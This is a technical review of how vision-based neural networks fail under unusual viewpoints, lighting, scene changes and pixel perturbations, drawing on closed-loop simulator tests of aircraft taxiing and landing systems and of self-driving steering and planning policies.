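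The objection applies more strongly to the 97% error rate in the earlier experiment. Inception-v3 had to choose from 1,000 labels, including several similar types of van and lorry, and nobody measured how well people label the same random poses. Some of those objects were probably so far from the camera, or so close to it, that a person would have struggled too. Ollikka and colleagues made the choice of label easier by offering only two options and avoiding pairs that a non-specialist might confuse. Their results show that networks make gross errors that people do not, but not how many of the 97% were such errors.

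### Newer models

Large vision-language models, which take images and text as input, have improved at recognizing familiar objects from different angles. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro as a group did well at this. But on 16 to 18 of 50 tests, each model scored so far below healthy adults that a clinician would consider a person with that score impaired. The models did especially poorly on overlapping shapes and on simple visual judgements, such as comparing lengths and sizes. Their good result on rotated objects is hard to reconcile with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 62.5% in the earlier comparison, although the two studies used different images and questions.

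More recent tests mostly measure whether a model can tell how an object is oriented. In *VISTA* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly identified the front of 63 out of 68 household appliances and appliance parts, compared with 38 for GPT-4o. Judging the size of a rotation is much harder. *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of photographs of products on a turntable. GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether the object had turned in 97.9% of cases. When it had to classify the rotation as small, medium or large, it scored 53.1%, compared with 88.9% for people and 33.3% for guessing. It scored 37.5% at picking the view that a given rotation would produce, compared with 87.2% for people.

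Wang and colleagues examined three open models closely. When asked for the exact angle of rotation, the models answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees more than 90% of the time, even when they received no images. Yet a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations estimated the rough size of the rotation better than the models' answers did. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) similarly found accurate information about two-dimensional orientation in the image-processing parts of several models. At least some of the problem therefore lies in how the models use the information their image encoders extract.

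Models also still have difficulty recognizing a whole scene from a new viewpoint. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna matched every scene correctly when the viewpoint stayed the same, but only 35% after it moved by 45 degrees. People matched 90%. All the scores are multiples of 5%, so each is probably based on about 20 trials, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

These tests don't replace repeating the human comparison directly, because a model can name an overturned bus without knowing how far it has turned. Models that do well on average can also still fail in cases that a search can find. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, started from ordinary photographs and searched for changes in the objects' position and orientation that would mislead vision-language models. They found such changes for a range of models and could reproduce them with physical objects.

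### How often unusual poses matter on the road

These error rates do not measure how often a classifier would fail on the road, where almost every vehicle is within 10 degrees of upright in both pitch and roll. When pitch and roll each vary evenly over the full circle, only about 0.6% of poses are that close to upright. A classifier could therefore fail on nearly all of the random poses and still recognize most of the traffic it meets.

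Abbas and Deny found a much smaller loss on real objects that people filmed while walking around them. Accuracy was 5.2 points lower on average than on ordinary photographs of the same types of object, and four networks trained on very large data sets lost almost no accuracy. People walking around an object rarely film it from below, and cameras on cars rarely do either. Some closed-loop driving tests include cars parked at odd angles, which are far more common than overturned cars.

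Overturned vehicles are worth testing even though they are rare, because hitting a lorry that is lying across a lane is very dangerous. A missed detection would probably matter more than a wrong label, since the planner may still brake for a lorry that the camera network labels as a boat.

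## An aircraft taxiing network tested in a flight simulator

Only a closed-loop test can show whether a wrong label on a single picture changes how a vehicle moves. In 2020, Fremont and colleagues, from Boeing and universities in California, ran one of the most detailed tests of this kind. They used the X-Plane flight simulator to test TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps a taxiing plane on the centreline of a runway.

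TaxiNet has two main parts, a neural network and a hand-written controller. The network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the plane's right wing and estimates the cross-track error and the heading error, which is the angle between the plane's direction and the runway's. The controller turns these two estimates into a steering angle.

Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network without describing its training images, so they began the search without knowing where it was likely to be weak. After drawing their first conclusions, they learned the training settings, trained their own copy and repeated every experiment. The copy behaved qualitatively the same way, and all the published figures come from it.

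### Random runs

The Scenic program for the first experiment varied six semantic parameters.

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Starting distance along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m |
| Starting offset from the centreline | Up to 8 m left or right |
| Starting heading | Up to 30 degrees off the centreline |
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |
| Clouds | Six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | None in two thirds of runs, otherwise 25% to 100% |

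The program combined rain only with cloud types that can produce it. The lower limit for rain was 25% because the simulator seemed to draw none below about that setting.

Each run lasted 30 seconds. Fremont and colleagues used the weaker specification described earlier, which gives the plane 10 seconds to come within 1.5 m of the centreline.

In more than 4,000 runs, TaxiNet satisfied the specification 55.2% of the time. The plane left the runway entirely in 9.1% of runs, or about a fifth of those that failed. The runs were sampled at random, not chosen by a guided search, so 55.2% is a fair estimate of the success rate in this scenario, accurate to within about 1.5 percentage points. It doesn't apply to ordinary taxiing, because few planes would start 8 m off the centerline or point 30 degrees away from it.

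### Finding the causes

VerifAI saved the six parameters and the robustness value ρ of every run in a table. There were few enough parameters that the researchers could look for patterns by plotting ρ against each one.

TaxiNet performed about equally well from most starting points along the runway, but for starts between roughly 1,350 and 1,500 m the median ρ fell to about −30, which means the plane strayed more than 31 m from the centreline. The airport map shows a second runway crossing the first at about 1,450 m, and in camera images taken there, the crossing hides both the centreline and the edge markings. About 7.5% of random starts fall in this stretch, and at least half of those runs left the runway, so the crossing probably accounts for 40% or more of all the runs that left it.

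TaxiNet's network estimates the plane's position from the current image alone, so it cannot use earlier images when the markings are not visible. A pilot who lost sight of them for a few seconds would continue straight ahead.

The plane also consistently failed to follow the centreline in the early morning, while almost all runs in the late morning succeeded. Fremont and colleagues attribute the early failures to dim light. They did not test this separately, but at 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, which supports their explanation.

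At 2 pm clouds had the opposite effect, and TaxiNet did worse under a clear sky. A plot of ρ against cloud type alone would have mixed the two effects and might have shown very little. The researchers saw them only when they plotted performance by time of day separately for each cloud type.

TaxiNet did poorly on clear afternoons, even though the runway was bright and easy to see. It did very well at noon, the brightest time of day, so too much light could not be the reason. Fremont and colleagues compared images from different times and noticed that the plane's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Because clouds made the shadow much fainter, they suspected that it was disrupting the network's estimates.

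To test this idea, they wrote a new scenario with a clear sky and a fixed starting position, in which only the time of day varied. They ran it both as usual and with X-Plane's shadow rendering switched off. Performance fluctuated strongly throughout the afternoon in the normal runs, but the fluctuations disappeared without shadows.

Comparing the two sets of runs gives much better evidence than the plots alone, because only the shadows differed between them. The sun's height, the colour of the light and the brightness of the runway also change during the afternoon, and any of them could have produced the same pattern in the plots. The setting removes every shadow in the scene, not just the plane's, but the plane is the obvious source of shadows on an open runway.

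On a runway with a different orientation, the shadow would enter the camera's view at another time of day, or perhaps not at all. Recording only that "TaxiNet fails between 2 and 3 pm" would therefore mislead engineers about other airports.

Fremont and colleagues thought tyre marks might cause trouble, and their first scenarios added a mark to the runway and varied its position and appearance. The mark had a negligible effect on TaxiNet, so they removed it. This result covers only a single simulated mark, while real runways can have many overlapping ones where planes touch down.

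### Replacing the network's estimates with true values

A plane may miss the centreline because of a poor controller rather than a poor network. To find out which caused the failures, Fremont and colleagues reran the counterexamples with the same controller but replaced the network's estimates with the simulator's true cross-track and heading errors. Every run then satisfied the specification, so all the failures came from errors in the network's output.

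TaxiNet failed more often when the plane started at an extreme angle or far from the centreline. When accurate estimates replaced the network's, the controller brought the plane back in time even from these positions, so the network must estimate position poorly from such viewpoints.

Engineers can use the same method on any modular system whose simulator provides the true values. It shows that correct perception would have prevented the failure, but perception may not be the only part worth improving. A different controller might cope better with the same wrong estimates, for example by ignoring sudden jumps.

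Fremont and colleagues tested TaxiNet on one runway in one simulator, and they describe it as a simple prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy. They also chose the range of conditions, and did not test night, snow or other aircraft on the runway. Retraining the network on more varied images removed its dependence on time of day and clouds, but the plane still had trouble at the crossing.

### Other taxiing networks

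Researchers at NASA found the same sensitivity to shadows in separate X-Plane tests. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, by He, Yu and colleagues, describes tests of a centreline-tracking system from an unnamed industrial partner. The system has the same design as TaxiNet, and one of the researchers worked at Boeing, so the two systems may be closely related. A run succeeded if the plane stayed within 40 feet (12 m) of the centreline, a limit eight times as wide as Boeing's. The success rate was high between about 9 am and 1 pm, lower in the early morning, and very low once part of the wing cast a shadow on the runway.

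The likely reason is that the network had trained only on images from 9 am, according to NASA researchers He and Schumann in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2024). Images from earlier in the morning were darker than any in the training set, and afternoon images contained a shadow that the training images lacked. He and Schumann inferred the shadow's role from the images, whereas Fremont and colleagues tested it by switching the shadow off, but the two sets of results support each other. As a simple safeguard, He and Schumann proposed allowing the system to operate only between 9 am and 2:30 pm.

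A taxiing system can also check for unfamiliar images as a safeguard. In X-Plane tests described in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), a system that did this effectively avoided failures and had few unnecessary interruptions.

He and colleagues also simulated faults in the camera. In most of the failed runs with altered brightness and contrast, the plane veered left and eventually ran off the runway. They modelled dirt on the lens as a black square 10 pixels wide. The square had little effect in most parts of the image but caused large errors near the horizon and near the plane's front wheel. He and Schumann compared two networks and found that the one that performed better overall was also more sensitive to dirt.

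One run in the brightness and contrast experiment failed because the simulated engine had run out of fuel and the plane never moved, not because of a perception error. An automatic oracle recorded it as an ordinary failure, and the researchers noticed it only because they plotted where each run ended.

Boeing's network is not publicly available, so many researchers use TinyTaxiNet, a much smaller open-source network. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) reports 1,996 runs of it in X-Plane, lasting 200 seconds on average. The runs varied the time of day, cloud cover, and starting offset and heading. To meet the safety requirements, the aircraft had to stay within 5 m of the centreline and within 5 degrees of its direction. In the scenarios set aside for testing, it exceeded the distance limit in 52% and the heading limit in 21.9%.

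The difference between the two figures has an interesting explanation. In many runs the plane followed an imaginary line parallel to the centreline and more than 5 m away from it. The controller's formula shows how this can happen. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, give it for a benchmark based on TinyTaxiNet:

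steering angle = −0.74 × estimated cross-track error − 0.44 × estimated heading error

Suppose the plane is 6 m to the right of the centreline and parallel to it, but the network outputs zero for both errors. The steering angle is then also zero, so the plane continues straight ahead, still 6 m from the centreline. Its heading remains correct, so it violates only the distance limit. A network can make this kind of mistake when it confuses other runway markings with the centreline, as *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes.

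### From testing to proof

TinyTaxiNet is small enough to verify mathematically because its input images are only 8 by 16 pixels. The main obstacle is the simulator, X-Plane, because no one can write a usable formula for how it draws a runway. Researchers therefore train a second, generative network to produce an image for any position of the plane, and analyse the whole control loop as a mathematical function.

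Akinwande and colleagues built a small image model whose inputs include physical conditions such as lighting. Its runway images were closer to X-Plane's than earlier models' images were, but the researchers used the taxiing system only for this comparison and did not look for new failures in it.

They did complete a proof for a simulated car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and used an existing model to generate greyscale images. They proved that the car always stops in time in 6,536 cells, whatever image the model produces, and found at least one failing run in each of the other 3,464. A single failing run marks a whole cell as unsafe, so the 35% of cells marked unsafe is not the share of runs that fail. The proof covers only images the model can produce, so it applies to a real camera only as far as the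 model is accurate.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes a taxiing network among its test problems. The task is to determine whether the network's output stays close to that of a simpler linear model, which is a narrower question than whether the plane stays on the runway.

### Landing with a camera

Landing is harder to automate than taxiing because the aircraft also has to control its height, speed and rate of descent. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2021), Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues built a landing system for a small twin-engined plane and used Breach, a falsification tool, to search for failures in X-Plane.

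Only the first stage of the plane's vision system is learned. A YOLO detector, retrained on 450 simulated images, draws a box around the runway. Conventional algorithms then match points inside the box to reference pictures, locate the runway's corners or markings, and use them to calculate the plane's position and orientation. A hand-written controller follows the standard 3-degree descent path.

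The specification for the final approach limits forward speed, sideways speed, rate of descent, sideways position and height. To check whether these limits were reasonable, Shoouri and colleagues applied them to recordings of two real flights, one by an airliner and one by a light aircraft. Both flights violated the forward speed limit, and the airliner also violated the height limit at the end. The researchers suspect that noisy measurements caused these violations, and note that the limits are rough estimates that pilots do not have to follow exactly. A landing that violates the specification is therefore not necessarily dangerous.

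The researchers first flew the plane using true position data, then added larger and larger errors until the approach violated the specification. The vision system's errors were within the range the controller could tolerate, and the plane met the specification when it used the vision system and started on the correct descent path. They then varied the starting position in 1 m steps, up to 10 m too high, too low, or to either side. The table shows the offsets from which the approach generally still met the specification.

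| Source of position data | Sideways offset | Vertical offset |
|---|---|---|
| True values from the simulator | −6 to 7 m | −9 to 8 m |
| Vision system | −4 to 6 m | −7 to 6 m |

The top row is again a test with true values in place of the estimates. Unlike with TaxiNet, some starts failed even with perfect position data, so the controller or the strictness of the specification must have caused those failures. The vision system reduced the range of acceptable starts by about 40%, measured as the area of the rectangle in the table. It also made the boundary less clear, so that some starts failed while others close by succeeded.

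Most violations involved too much sideways speed after a large sideways offset, or a wrong rate of descent after a large vertical one. In a few cases the vision system stopped producing reasonable estimates, usually when the plane oscillated so severely that the runway left the camera's view. The controller then had no usable position estimate for correcting the oscillation. A component test on images from normal approaches would have missed this failure, because the runway is always visible in those images.

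These tests do not show whether the learned detector or the conventional algorithms caused the estimation errors. The search was also fairly limited. The simulations included no wind, for example, and to measure how much error the controller could tolerate, the researchers disturbed one quantity at a time and tried only five samples at each level.

### Recent landing tests

Newer landing systems have done well in closed-loop simulation, mostly in small tests. *FalconWing* (2025) describes a very light indoor plane with a learned, camera-based landing controller. The simulated plane landed successfully from all ten starting positions, an average of 0.37 m from the centreline, compared with 0.15 m for a controller that received the true position. This result is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

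*Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2024) reports that a simulated air taxi landed safely and avoided collisions throughout the tested range of conditions, with ten trials per scenario. It also warns that simulation alone may miss some types of failure.

A larger test of a drone found many more failures, most of them outside the learned part. *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems* (2025) tested three versions of a system that had to find a marker on the ground and land on it in 150 simulated scenarios. The first version succeeded in only 24.67% of them, mainly because it could hardly avoid obstacles. The second replaced a conventional marker detector with a YOLO network and had 31% fewer collisions. The third, which also had a new avoidance system, performed best overall and landed successfully far more often.

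The learned detectors clearly outperformed the conventional one, although failures in the landing phase rose slightly after the switch to YOLO. Better perception would not prevent most of the third version's failures, which happened because the drone could not follow sharp corners in its planned path or planned a new path only when it was already too close to an obstacle.

Much of the other recent work on landing tests perception separately from control. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, developed a network that estimates an aircraft's position from images of the runway, and a check that rejects faulty estimates during flight. They evaluated it on a fixed set of images. *PASS* (2026) introduces a simulator that generates camera images and motion-sensor data for landing approaches at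 several airports. Its aircraft follow prescribed paths, so errors in the estimated position do not affect where they fly. The simulator is well suited to measuring how accurate the estimates are, but it could not have produced the oscillation that moved the runway out of view in the 2021 tests.

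## When a perception error becomes a system failure

A wrong position estimate harms a vehicle only through the controller's response. A large error may barely move the vehicle if it lasts only a moment, while a small error that persists can steer it off its path. The taxiing controller from the previous section is simple enough that a short calculation can show this.

### A brief error and a lasting one

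Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, model a small plane that taxis at 5 m/s and has 5 m between its front and back wheels. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, express the steering law given earlier as a turn rate:

u = tan(−0.74 × estimated cross-track error − 0.44 × estimated heading error)

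The cross-track error is in metres and the heading error in degrees, both positive to the right. The expression in brackets is the steering angle in degrees, and u is the turn rate in radians per second. At small angles, each degree of steering turns the plane by about one degree per second.

Suppose the plane is on the centreline and parallel to it, but the network estimates that it is 5 m to the right. The steering angle is −0.74 × 5 = −3.7 degrees, so u = tan(−3.7°) = −0.065 rad/s, and the plane starts turning left at 3.7 degrees per second. If the estimates are correct again after one second, the plane has turned about 3 degrees. It drifts about 0.5 m from the centreline before the controller brings it back, which is well within Boeing's limit of 1.5 m.

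If the network always places the plane 2 m too far to the right, the controller steers left until the estimate is zero. The plane is then 2 m left of the centreline and stays there, so this smaller error violates the limit permanently. A constant heading error has the same effect. If the network reads the heading 3 degrees too far to the right, the plane settles 0.44 × 3 / 0.74 = 1.8 m left of the centreline.

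Neither error takes the plane off a 20 m wide runway, because the estimate still changes as the plane moves. An estimate that stays constant is more dangerous. If the network outputs "1 m to the right" wherever the plane is, the plane settles on a heading 1.7 degrees to the left and drifts sideways at 0.15 m/s. The error is only 1 m at the start, but the plane leaves the runway after about 70 seconds.

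### Finding every unsafe start

Chakraborty and Bansal looked for all the starting positions from which the network would steer the plane off the runway. To find them, they computed a backward reachable tube, the set of all states from which a system will reach an unsafe state within a given time. Here, a state is the plane's cross-track error, its distance along the runway and its heading. A state is unsafe if the plane is at least 10 m from the centreline, which puts it at or beyond the runway's edge.

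They divided each of the three quantities into 101 values, which gives a grid of about 1.03 million states. The grid covers 11 m to either side of the centreline, a 150 m stretch of runway and headings up to 28 degrees to either side. X-Plane rendered the camera image for each state, the network estimated the two errors from it, and the steering law gave the turn rate, which determines how the plane moves from that state. An algorithm then worked backwards from the unsafe states to find the states that lead to them.

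The analysis took about 6.5 hours, while simulating a separate run from every state would have taken more than two months. It is an approximation rather than a proof because the network could behave differently between grid points, which are 0.22 m apart across the runway and 1.5 m apart along it.

Some starts are unsafe even with perfect perception. A plane that is 9 m to the right and points 25 degrees further right crosses the edge in about 0.6 seconds, before the steering law can straighten it. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore computed a second tube using the true errors, much as Fremont and colleagues had replaced the network's estimates in their counterexamples. Any start in the first tube but not the second is unsafe because of the network.

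### Runway edges and a misleading marking

Most of the failures attributable to the network occurred near the runway's edges. When the plane is close to an edge and points away from the centreline, the camera captures only a small part of the runway, and the position estimates are poor. Large errors and system failures coincide here, partly because the plane has little room to recover.

The tube was also larger on the right of the centreline than on the left. It was symmetric when the estimates were perfect, so neither the plane's motion nor the steering law can explain the difference. The likely cause is the camera's position on the right wing, which gives it a wider view of the runway when the plane is on the left.

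The unsafe region was unusually large for starts 110 m along the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal simulated a run from this region and looked at the camera images. The network had apparently mistaken a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, and the controller steered towards it until the plane left the runway.

To check this, they covered the marking with a patch of the runway's colour and repeated the run from the same start. The plane now taxied successfully. Only the marking had changed, so it must have caused this failure. They also blended the brighter marking from the morning image, to varying degrees, into a night-time image in which the marking was faint. The fainter the marking, the smaller the error in the estimated position.

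Darkness therefore helped at this spot, and the plane stayed on the runway at night from the same start. But further along, near the left edge, the network could not detect the centreline at night, and the plane left the runway from a start that was safe in the morning.

A random search needed 145 runs on average to find one failure caused by the marking. At that rate, 4,000 random runs, about as many as Fremont and colleagues carried out, would produce roughly 28 such failures, which could easily go unnoticed among hundreds of others.

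Katz and colleagues had already proved that what appears to be the same network keeps the plane on the runway from almost any position if its heading error is reasonably small. The two results are compatible because the proof covers images from a generative model trained on a 200 m stretch that begins about 300 m along the runway, while Chakraborty and Bansal examined the stretch from 100 to 250 m.

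Researchers also applied the method to a wheeled robot that uses camera images to navigate offices. Small errors in its chosen path were harmless in open space but caused collisions next to tables and chairs. The robot also drove into one wall. When the researchers gave that wall the colour of another wall, the robot's neural network chose a better path.

### Large errors that do no harm

If large estimation errors reliably led to failures, engineers could skip closed-loop testing and look for inaccurate estimates. Chakraborty, Bansal and Aryaman Gupta tested this idea in a 2024 follow-up, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*. They trained a neural network to approximate the tube, which let them cover three times of day, two types of cloud cover and five runways.

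They then compared the tube with simpler ways of labelling an image as unsafe. One method did so if the network's estimation error exceeded a threshold. It flagged some states from which the plane taxied safely and missed others from which it left the runway. Changing the threshold did not solve the problem.

Another method used five copies of the network, trained from different random starting weights, and labelled an image unsafe if their estimates disagreed. In one region, all five made similar mistakes with high confidence, so the method missed real failures. Near the middle of the runway, their estimates disagreed although the plane was safe, so the method raised false alarms.

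The comparison includes maps for only one test environment and no overall error rates for the simpler methods. It also doesn't prove that the small errors caused the failures, since a plane that starts with a good estimate may encounter an image that causes a large error a few seconds later. The cause hardly matters for a warning system, because the warning has to come before the large error occurs.

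A classifier trained on labels from the tube detected 98% of unsafe images on average in evening light, which its training images did not include. A safeguard that slowed the plane whenever the classifier raised an alarm reduced the share of unsafe states from 25.75% to 14.83%.

### Steering errors on recorded images

Researchers have had the same argument about networks that steer cars. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) calls tests on fixed images ineffective for networks in production, because testers cannot trace how small errors lead to a failure. Two earlier studies support this view. In 2018 Codevilla and colleagues found no correlation between networks' errors on recorded images and how well they drove in the CARLA simulator. In 2020 Haq and colleagues found that in many simulated runs the car left its lane even though its average steering error was small, which they attributed to errors accumulating.

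In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the second study and reached a different conclusion. They suspected that averaging over a whole run had hidden large errors just before the failure. They tested two steering networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, on a radio-controlled car and a simulated copy of it. In half the runs, effects such as fog or blur in the images made the car leave the road. The table shows how many runs had a mean steering error above a fixed threshold.

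| Car and period measured | Network | Failed runs above threshold | Successful runs above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, whole run | Autumn | 7 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Simulated, whole run | Chauffeur | 9 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Simulated, last 3 seconds before failure | Autumn | 16 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Simulated, last 3 seconds before failure | Chauffeur | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Physical, last 3 seconds before failure | Autumn | 16 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
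| Physical, last 3 seconds before failure | Chauffeur | 18 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

With the shorter period, the steering error and the outcome of the run agreed in 94% and 100% of simulated cases and in 83% and 86% of physical ones. In the false alarms the researchers examined, the network had steered safely but differently from the human driver whose steering was treated as correct.

These figures show that large errors usually precede a failure. They don't show that engineers could have predicted the failure without driving the car, because the images from the last 3 seconds before a failure exist only if the car has already left the road. The comparison was also easy, because every failed run had degraded images and every successful run had clean ones.

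### The same comparison on a full-size car

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested 72 kinds of camera and lidar disturbance on recorded data. They then drove a Volkswagen Passat along a street with parked cars and added the disturbances to its live sensor data, except those that took too long to compute while driving.

In the camera tests, a neural network steered the car. On recorded images, simulated raindrops changed the network's steering with a mean squared error of 0.80, yet the car completed the route at the highest severity. A filter that keeps only fine detail produced an error of 0.10, but the car hit an obstacle after 96% of the route at the highest severity. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that tests on recordings give only limited guidance.

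Their published results look better for such tests when grouped by the size of the error.

| Mean squared steering error on recorded images | Camera disturbances driven | Caused a failure on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.2 to 1.0 | 12 | 7 |
| Below 0.2 | 18 | 2 |

The recordings were therefore fairly good for telling dangerous disturbances from mostly harmless ones, but not for judging the cases in between. The car seems to have driven only once under most settings, so chance may explain some of the exceptions.

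For lidar, the recordings barely helped predict which disturbances would make the car fail. Of the 20 disturbances tested while driving, 16 caused a failure, and the four harmless ones left between 74% and 97% of the original detections intact. One type of random noise preserved 94% of detections, but the car failed after 10% of the route. The researchers noticed that parked vehicles briefly disappeared from the list of objects and reappeared, which probably kept the planner from settling on a path. An average over all frames hides these brief disappearances. The lidar software grouped points into objects with a hand-written geometric method, so these were not failures of a learned detector.

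Modular stacks can also absorb many errors. *MoDitector* (2025) reports that moderate random noise added to the outputs of the perception, prediction and planning modules caused at most 17% of runs to fail. Random errors tend to cancel out over time, so this result is weak evidence that stacks can absorb errors that persist.

### Scores for end-to-end policies

Developers often test end-to-end policies in open loop, where the policy plans a path for a recorded situation but the plan does not affect its next input. A common score is the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path.

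*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares such scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 short routes in CARLA. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores rank the policies identically and −1 if they rank them in opposite order. For seven policies, the paper reports a correlation of −0.36 between distance from the human path and driving score, although the figures in its table give −0.14. A useful error measure should have a correlation close to −1, and with only seven policies neither value is statistically distinguishable from zero.

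NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, did much better. It plays out each 4-second plan against recorded traffic and scores it on collisions, departures from the drivable area, progress and comfort. Across eight policies, its overall score had a correlation of 0.90 with the driving score. The correlation was 0.83 for the progress score alone and only 0.45 for the collision score, partly because all eight policies had nearly the same collision score (97.8 to 99.5 out of 100).

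The SafeDrive policy had the best NAVSIM scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but ranked fifth in closed-loop testing on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, since Bench2Drive multiplies a route's score by 0.7 each time the car drives too slowly. If they are right, SafeDrive's lower rank reflects Bench2Drive's scoring rules rather than a hidden danger.

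A correlation of 0.90 is encouraging, but it comes from eight policies that also differ in their sensors and training data. Bench2Drive scores vary by about 5 points between runs of the same policy, enough to swap the ranks of some neighbouring policies. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore treats NAVSIM scores as proxy evidence. Recorded traffic cannot react to the policy, and the recordings contain only positions that a human driver reached, so they omit those that the policy's own mistakes would lead to.

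*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes weighting each error by the model's uncertainty to refine tests on recordings. The taxiing results are a reason for caution, because the five copies of that network were sometimes confidently wrong together.

Defenders of component tests do not claim that such tests can replace driving. Stocco and colleagues compare them to unit tests in ordinary software, which check one part using few resources and can reveal faulty training before anyone builds a simulation or risks a car. The case for component tests is strongest when engineers compare versions of the same system. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research in which, within one family of models, closed-loop failures fell predictably as open-loop error fell. This relationship did not hold between different designs.

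## Scene changes compared with pixel-level perturbations

The searches described so far change the scene and render it again. A larger body of research instead changes the pixels of a finished image, usually by too little for a person to notice. Researchers use the term "adversarial example" for an image altered in this way to cause an error. The two methods tend to find different failures, even in the same network.

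### Two search problems

Let F be a network and x an image that it handles correctly. A pixel-level search looks for a perturbation δ, with one number for each pixel value, such that

F(x + δ) ≠ F(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the perturbation, and ε is the limit on that size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

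A scene-level search works on the scene parameters θ, such as a car's position and the time of day. A renderer R turns them into an image, and the search looks for values of θ in a realistic set Θ such that

F(R(θ)) is wrong

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) treats scene changes and pixel-level perturbations as versions of one problem, in which a function G(x, δ) changes an image x using parameters δ. Adding small numbers to the pixels is the special case G(x, δ) = x + δ. A function that adds snow is another case, usually with far fewer parameters than the image has pixels.

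The number of parameters is the most important practical difference. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values that a pixel-level search can adjust independently, while Fremont and colleagues varied six parameters in their taxiing scenario. A search over more parameters can cause an error more easily, but the error is harder to explain.

Distance is easier to define for pixels than for scenes, because a change of 0.03 in brightness means the same thing everywhere in the image. In *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) note that scene parameters differ too much for a single measure to suit them all. For example, degrees of rotation can't be converted into hours of daylight. Testers therefore usually choose a range for each parameter, and the failure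 rate depends on those ranges.

A small pixel-level perturbation almost always leaves the correct answer unchanged. A scene change may alter the answer, but the simulator can often supply the new one. If the plane starts 2 m further to the right, for example, testers can read the new cross-track error from the simulator. When the answer is the name of an object, testers need to check that people can still recognize the object. Jain and colleagues showed 30 people images of objects that a classifier had mislabelled after scene changes, and the participants named the objects correctly 98% of the time.

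The people in that study rated the realism of the changes at only 6.35 out of 10 on average, so a rendered image is not always plausible. Pixel-level perturbations are usually much further from anything a camera could record. In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) took images with successful pixel-level perturbations and searched for lighting, materials and surface shapes that would produce the same images. For one network, only 8 of the 233 reconstructed images kept the wrong label, and in most cases the network went back to the correct one. Either no scenes would produce the perturbed images or the search could not find them.

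### Image disturbances on a taxiway

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) used pixel-level perturbations in a closed loop. They trained a small network to steer a plane along a taxiway in the X-Plane simulator, using one 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image each second. It did well in 400 ordinary runs with varied clouds and starting positions. After 20 seconds, the plane was 0.29 m from the centreline on average and about 1 m away at most.

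They then searched for a sequence of image disturbances that would take the plane 10 m from the centreline. For each image, a verification tool called Marabou computed the disturbance of a given size that changed the rudder command most. A second algorithm chose the size and direction of the disturbance at each step, so it chose only one number per second instead of 128. The table shows the results when every disturbance had the maximum size, measured on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

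| Largest change to a pixel | Plane left the taxiway | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | No | – |
| 0.027 | No | – |
| 0.028 | Yes | 26 s |
| 0.035 | Yes | 21 s |
| 0.040 | Yes | 11 s |

At 0.040, disturbances that always pushed the plane left were enough to cause a failure. At 0.035 they were not, but the search found a less obvious sequence that turned the plane right and then sharply left across the taxiway. The search found no failure at 0.027, but this does not prove safety, because it tried only some of the possible sequences, all from one starting position.

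Random disturbances were much less harmful. When Julian and colleagues tried 5,000 random patterns at each step and kept the most effective one, the plane stayed within 5 m of the centreline even with disturbances of size 0.035. The failures therefore required patterns computed for this particular network. The study ranks failures by likelihood, and its published values imply that disturbance size has a standard deviation of 0.01. On that scale, ordinary camera noise would practically never produce even the weakest sequence that caused a failure, which would need a disturbance of 2.8 standard deviations in the most harmful pattern every second for 26 seconds.

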